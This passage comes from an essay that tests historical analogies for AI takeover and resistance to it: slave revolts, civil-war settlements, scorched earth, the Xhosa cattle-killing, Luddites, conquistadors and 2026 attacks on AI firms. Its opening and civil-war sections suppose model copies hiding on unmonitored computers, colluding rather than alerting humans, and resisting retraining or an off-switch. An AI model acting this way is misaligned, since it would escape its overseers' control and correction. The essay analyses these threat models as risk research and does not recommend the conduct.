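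AI systems could meet similar conditions. Copies of a model might outnumber people, work together in data centers and find unmonitored computers to hide on, while companies and governments competed with one another. Researchers who study civil wars also emphasize opportunity. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) studied 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 and found that poverty, political instability and rough terrain predicted war much better than ethnic or religious divisions did. If this holds for AI systems, whether they can organize and escape may matter more than how badly people treat them, and giving them rights may not be enough to keep the peace.

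Informers ruined many revolts. In Virginia in 1800, two enslaved men told their owner about a planned uprising led by a man named Gabriel, and the authorities hanged Gabriel and more than twenty others. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human to the Hugging Face attack. Copies of one model may be less likely than people to inform on one another, though developers could train them to report such plans.

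The comparison fails most clearly on motives. Enslaved people wanted freedom for obvious reasons, and their owners were gravely wronging them. Whether an AI minds being owned depends on how its developers trained it, and nobody knows whether it can suffer. Developers can also retrain an AI to change its goals and copy it a million times, which owners couldn't do to an enslaved person. Retraining makes revolt easier to prevent, but Salib and Goldstein argue that it also gives the AI a motive to revolt.

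Civil wars offer a better guide to how such a conflict might end. Barbara Walter (1997) found that between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. Rebels who settle usually have to disarm and live under a government that could then break the agreement. Walter found that they were much more willing to sign if an outside power guaranteed their safety. An AI asked to accept an off-switch would be in a similar position, and it is not clear that any outside power could offer it that guarantee.

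### Burning the fields and killing the cattle

Nobody appears to have examined scorched earth or the Xhosa cattle-killing in any detail as analogies for resistance to AI, but both can be used to test the idea that people would wreck things they depend on in order to stop an AI. Vermeer's standard is that desperate measures must hurt the enemy more than they hurt people's ability to keep fighting, and it also applies to wars between humans.

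In 1812 the Russians retreated before Napoleon and destroyed much of the food and fodder his army needed. Fire destroyed most of Moscow after he entered the city, and many historians think its Russian governor was responsible. Napoleon could not feed his army there through the winter and had to leave. Destroying supplies worked because the French relied on local food and fodder, while the Russians could retreat to places that still had them.

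In June 1938, the Chinese government broke the dikes of the Yellow River to stop a Japanese advance. By most estimates, the flood and the resulting famine and disease killed hundreds of thousands of Chinese people. The flood gave the government some months to regroup, but the Japanese army changed its route and took Wuhan in October. The government had given villagers little or no warning, since that might have alerted the Japanese, and it blamed the breach on Japanese bombing. Officials planning a sudden blackout against an AI would face the same conflict, because warning the public could save lives but might also alert the AI.

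The Xhosa of southern Africa destroyed their food for a different reason. By 1856 they had lost a series of wars and much of their land to the British Cape Colony, and an imported disease was killing their cattle. A girl named Nongqawuse reported that spirits had told the people to kill all their cattle and destroy their grain. She said the dead would then rise, healthy herds would appear and the settlers would be driven into the sea. Historians estimate that the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle. Jeff Peires's *The Dead Will Arise* (1989) estimates that about 40,000 people starved and at least as many left to find work in the colony. The governor, Sir George Grey, used the famine to take land and break the power of the chiefs.

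The Xhosa cattle-killing did the British no harm, because they didn't depend on the cattle. Peires explains it as a response to the cattle disease as well as to conquest, so it wasn't simply an act of resistance. It could seem sensible to people whose herds were already dying, so calling it madness would be misleading.

When the dead didn't rise on the promised day, the movement's believers blamed the minority who had kept their cattle and pressed them to kill those animals too. People who shut down their power grid to stop an AI could reason the same way. If the AI survived, they could blame the countries that had left their servers on. They might be right, since one running data center could be enough for the AI. But the AI would also survive a shutdown that could never have worked. Governments would need to decide beforehand what result would make them turn the power back on.

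### The Luddites and the state

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Their quarrel was mainly with employers, although their name now suggests hatred of technology. Knitters in Nottinghamshire broke the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods, and often spared the same type of machine in a neighbor's workshop. The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) called this "collective bargaining by riot", since workers who could not legally form a union had few other ways to pressure an employer.

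The British government sent about 12,000 troops to the districts where Luddites were breaking machines, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Some employers raised wages for a time, but the machines remained in use.

Jedlička's remark that such revolts often had only short-lived direct effects fits the Luddites better than the Swing riots of 1830, when farm workers in southern England destroyed hundreds of the threshing machines that took away their winter work. The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Labor was cheap, so the machines saved farmers little, and some farmers had never wanted them much.

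Machine-breaking may therefore succeed when owners have little to lose by giving in. AI companies have spent enormous sums on their data centers and expect to earn back even more, so they are more like the mill owners than the farmers. In both English cases, the state sided with the owners and had enough loyal soldiers to win. The machines that the Luddites and Swing rioters broke could not defend themselves or bargain, as an AI might.

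### Attacks on the AI industry in 2026

In 2026, people attacked AI companies, their staff and the sites that serve them. Many of the grievances concerned local land, electricity and jobs, and none of the attacks was a revolt against an AI that ruled anyone.

Early in April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center project in his district, and left a note that read "no data centers" (Fortune, 2026; The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On April 10, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors say he then tried to burn down the company's headquarters and kill the people inside. According to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026), investigators think the 20-year-old suspect feared that AI could destroy humanity. He has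 pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson.

Other staff at AI companies were also threatened. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". He left without violence or an arrest. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

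In June, a bomb damaged an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center. A 23-year-old man faces five felony charges (Rossmann, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*, 2026). Prosecutors say he was injured in the blast and caused nearly $148,000 in damage (The Phoenix Focal, *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage*, 2026). The substation's location alone doesn't prove that the data center was the motive.

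In September, attackers wrecked AI offices in Montreal and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centers (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). One of the offices belonged to the research institute Mila (Darth Sahara, 2026, *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний и оставили призыв «Сожгите дата-центры»*). The attackers hit Mila even though its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI.

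Most opposition has been peaceful. *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026) found that most of those arrested at data center protests by early August had behaved peacefully, and that many had broken only petty rules. By September, though, local officials were reporting threats, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). Voters can be effective without violence. In April, after the council of a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis approved a data center, voters removed every council member who was up for election. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, notes that many groups critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack on Altman's home.

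*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) places these events in a history of violence against technology that goes back to before the Unabomber. In Germany, a group called Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research center, reports that one attack stopped production at a Tesla factory for several days in 2024. Early in 2026 the group burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity, most of whom presumably had nothing to do with the technology it opposes.

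Lubrano thinks the violence is escalating, but he says that nobody has compiled a global database of such attacks and that many past attacks have been mislabeled. The apparent rise could partly reflect the attention that followed the attack on Altman's home. Russell Lundberg, in *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*, compares the incidents to unrest during the Industrial Revolution. He expects localized violence around particular projects for now, but worries more about scattered anger becoming organized around a cause.

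These attacks show that some people will use violence over AI well before it rules them, which supports Jedlička's view that fear of the future can cause unrest in the present. They are poor evidence of how many people would fight an AI that took power. A takeover could lead millions of people who now reject violence to fight, or frighten many of today's attackers into giving up.

They could also make later resistance harder. Lubrano recommends protecting infrastructure with backups so that no single failure can bring a system down. This makes sense against arsonists, but a data center with more guards and its own reserve power would also be harder for people to switch off if a rogue AI were running there. Lubrano also warns that treating peaceful critics as a security threat could push some of them toward extremism, much as the ban on unions left Luddites with few lawful ways to bargain.

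### How to judge a historical comparison

Kokotajlo denies that he chose his three conquerors because they won. He first picked Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that the same period would have a third such conqueror, and then found Albuquerque. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he didn't pick two victories from a long list of failures against similar empires.

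His prediction was a real test, but an easy one, because he was looking only for a success. When someone asked him about failed conquistadors, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survivors of the expedition reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto led about 600 men through the same region from 1539, lost roughly half of them and made no lasting conquest. Albuquerque himself failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513. Three victories would be a 75% success rate if there were four attempts, but only 3% if there were a hundred.

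The three cases are also weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because Pizarro probably learned from Cortés and used a similar strategy. Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". His examples support that, but they can't be used to estimate w, the AI's chance of winning.

A comparison also has to identify what caused the result. Kokotajlo asks whether 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He doubts it, and concludes that equipment wasn't enough. Barnett points to Africa, where Europeans had similar advantages over many states but conquered most of the continent only in the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them from malaria. He concludes that disease mattered more than weapons. Kokotajlo replies that if malaria kept Europeans out, their weapons and cunning might have been enough in a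 place without malaria. The African case fits both readings, so it doesn't settle the argument, but it does show that a technological lead alone can be insufficient for centuries.

Once we know why one side won a historical conflict, we can ask whether the same cause would apply in a conflict with an AI. Cortés relied on local enemies of the Aztecs, and an AI could find human allies in the same way. The Spanish also benefited from immunity to smallpox, but an AI would have a similar advantage only if it could use a pathogen. The Norwegian teachers won because the government needed them, and people lose that leverage as machines replace them.

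Casting the AI in a historical role can settle the conclusion in advance. A writer who casts it as Cortés will predict a swift conquest, and one who casts it as Gabriel will predict a failed plot and a harsh crackdown. Which role fits depends on facts about the AI, such as whether it can act without people noticing and whether the people it needs are free to refuse. Large collections of cases avoid some of this problem. Critics have good objections to Chenoweth and Stephan's list of 323 campaigns, but they can make them because the list includes campaigns that failed.
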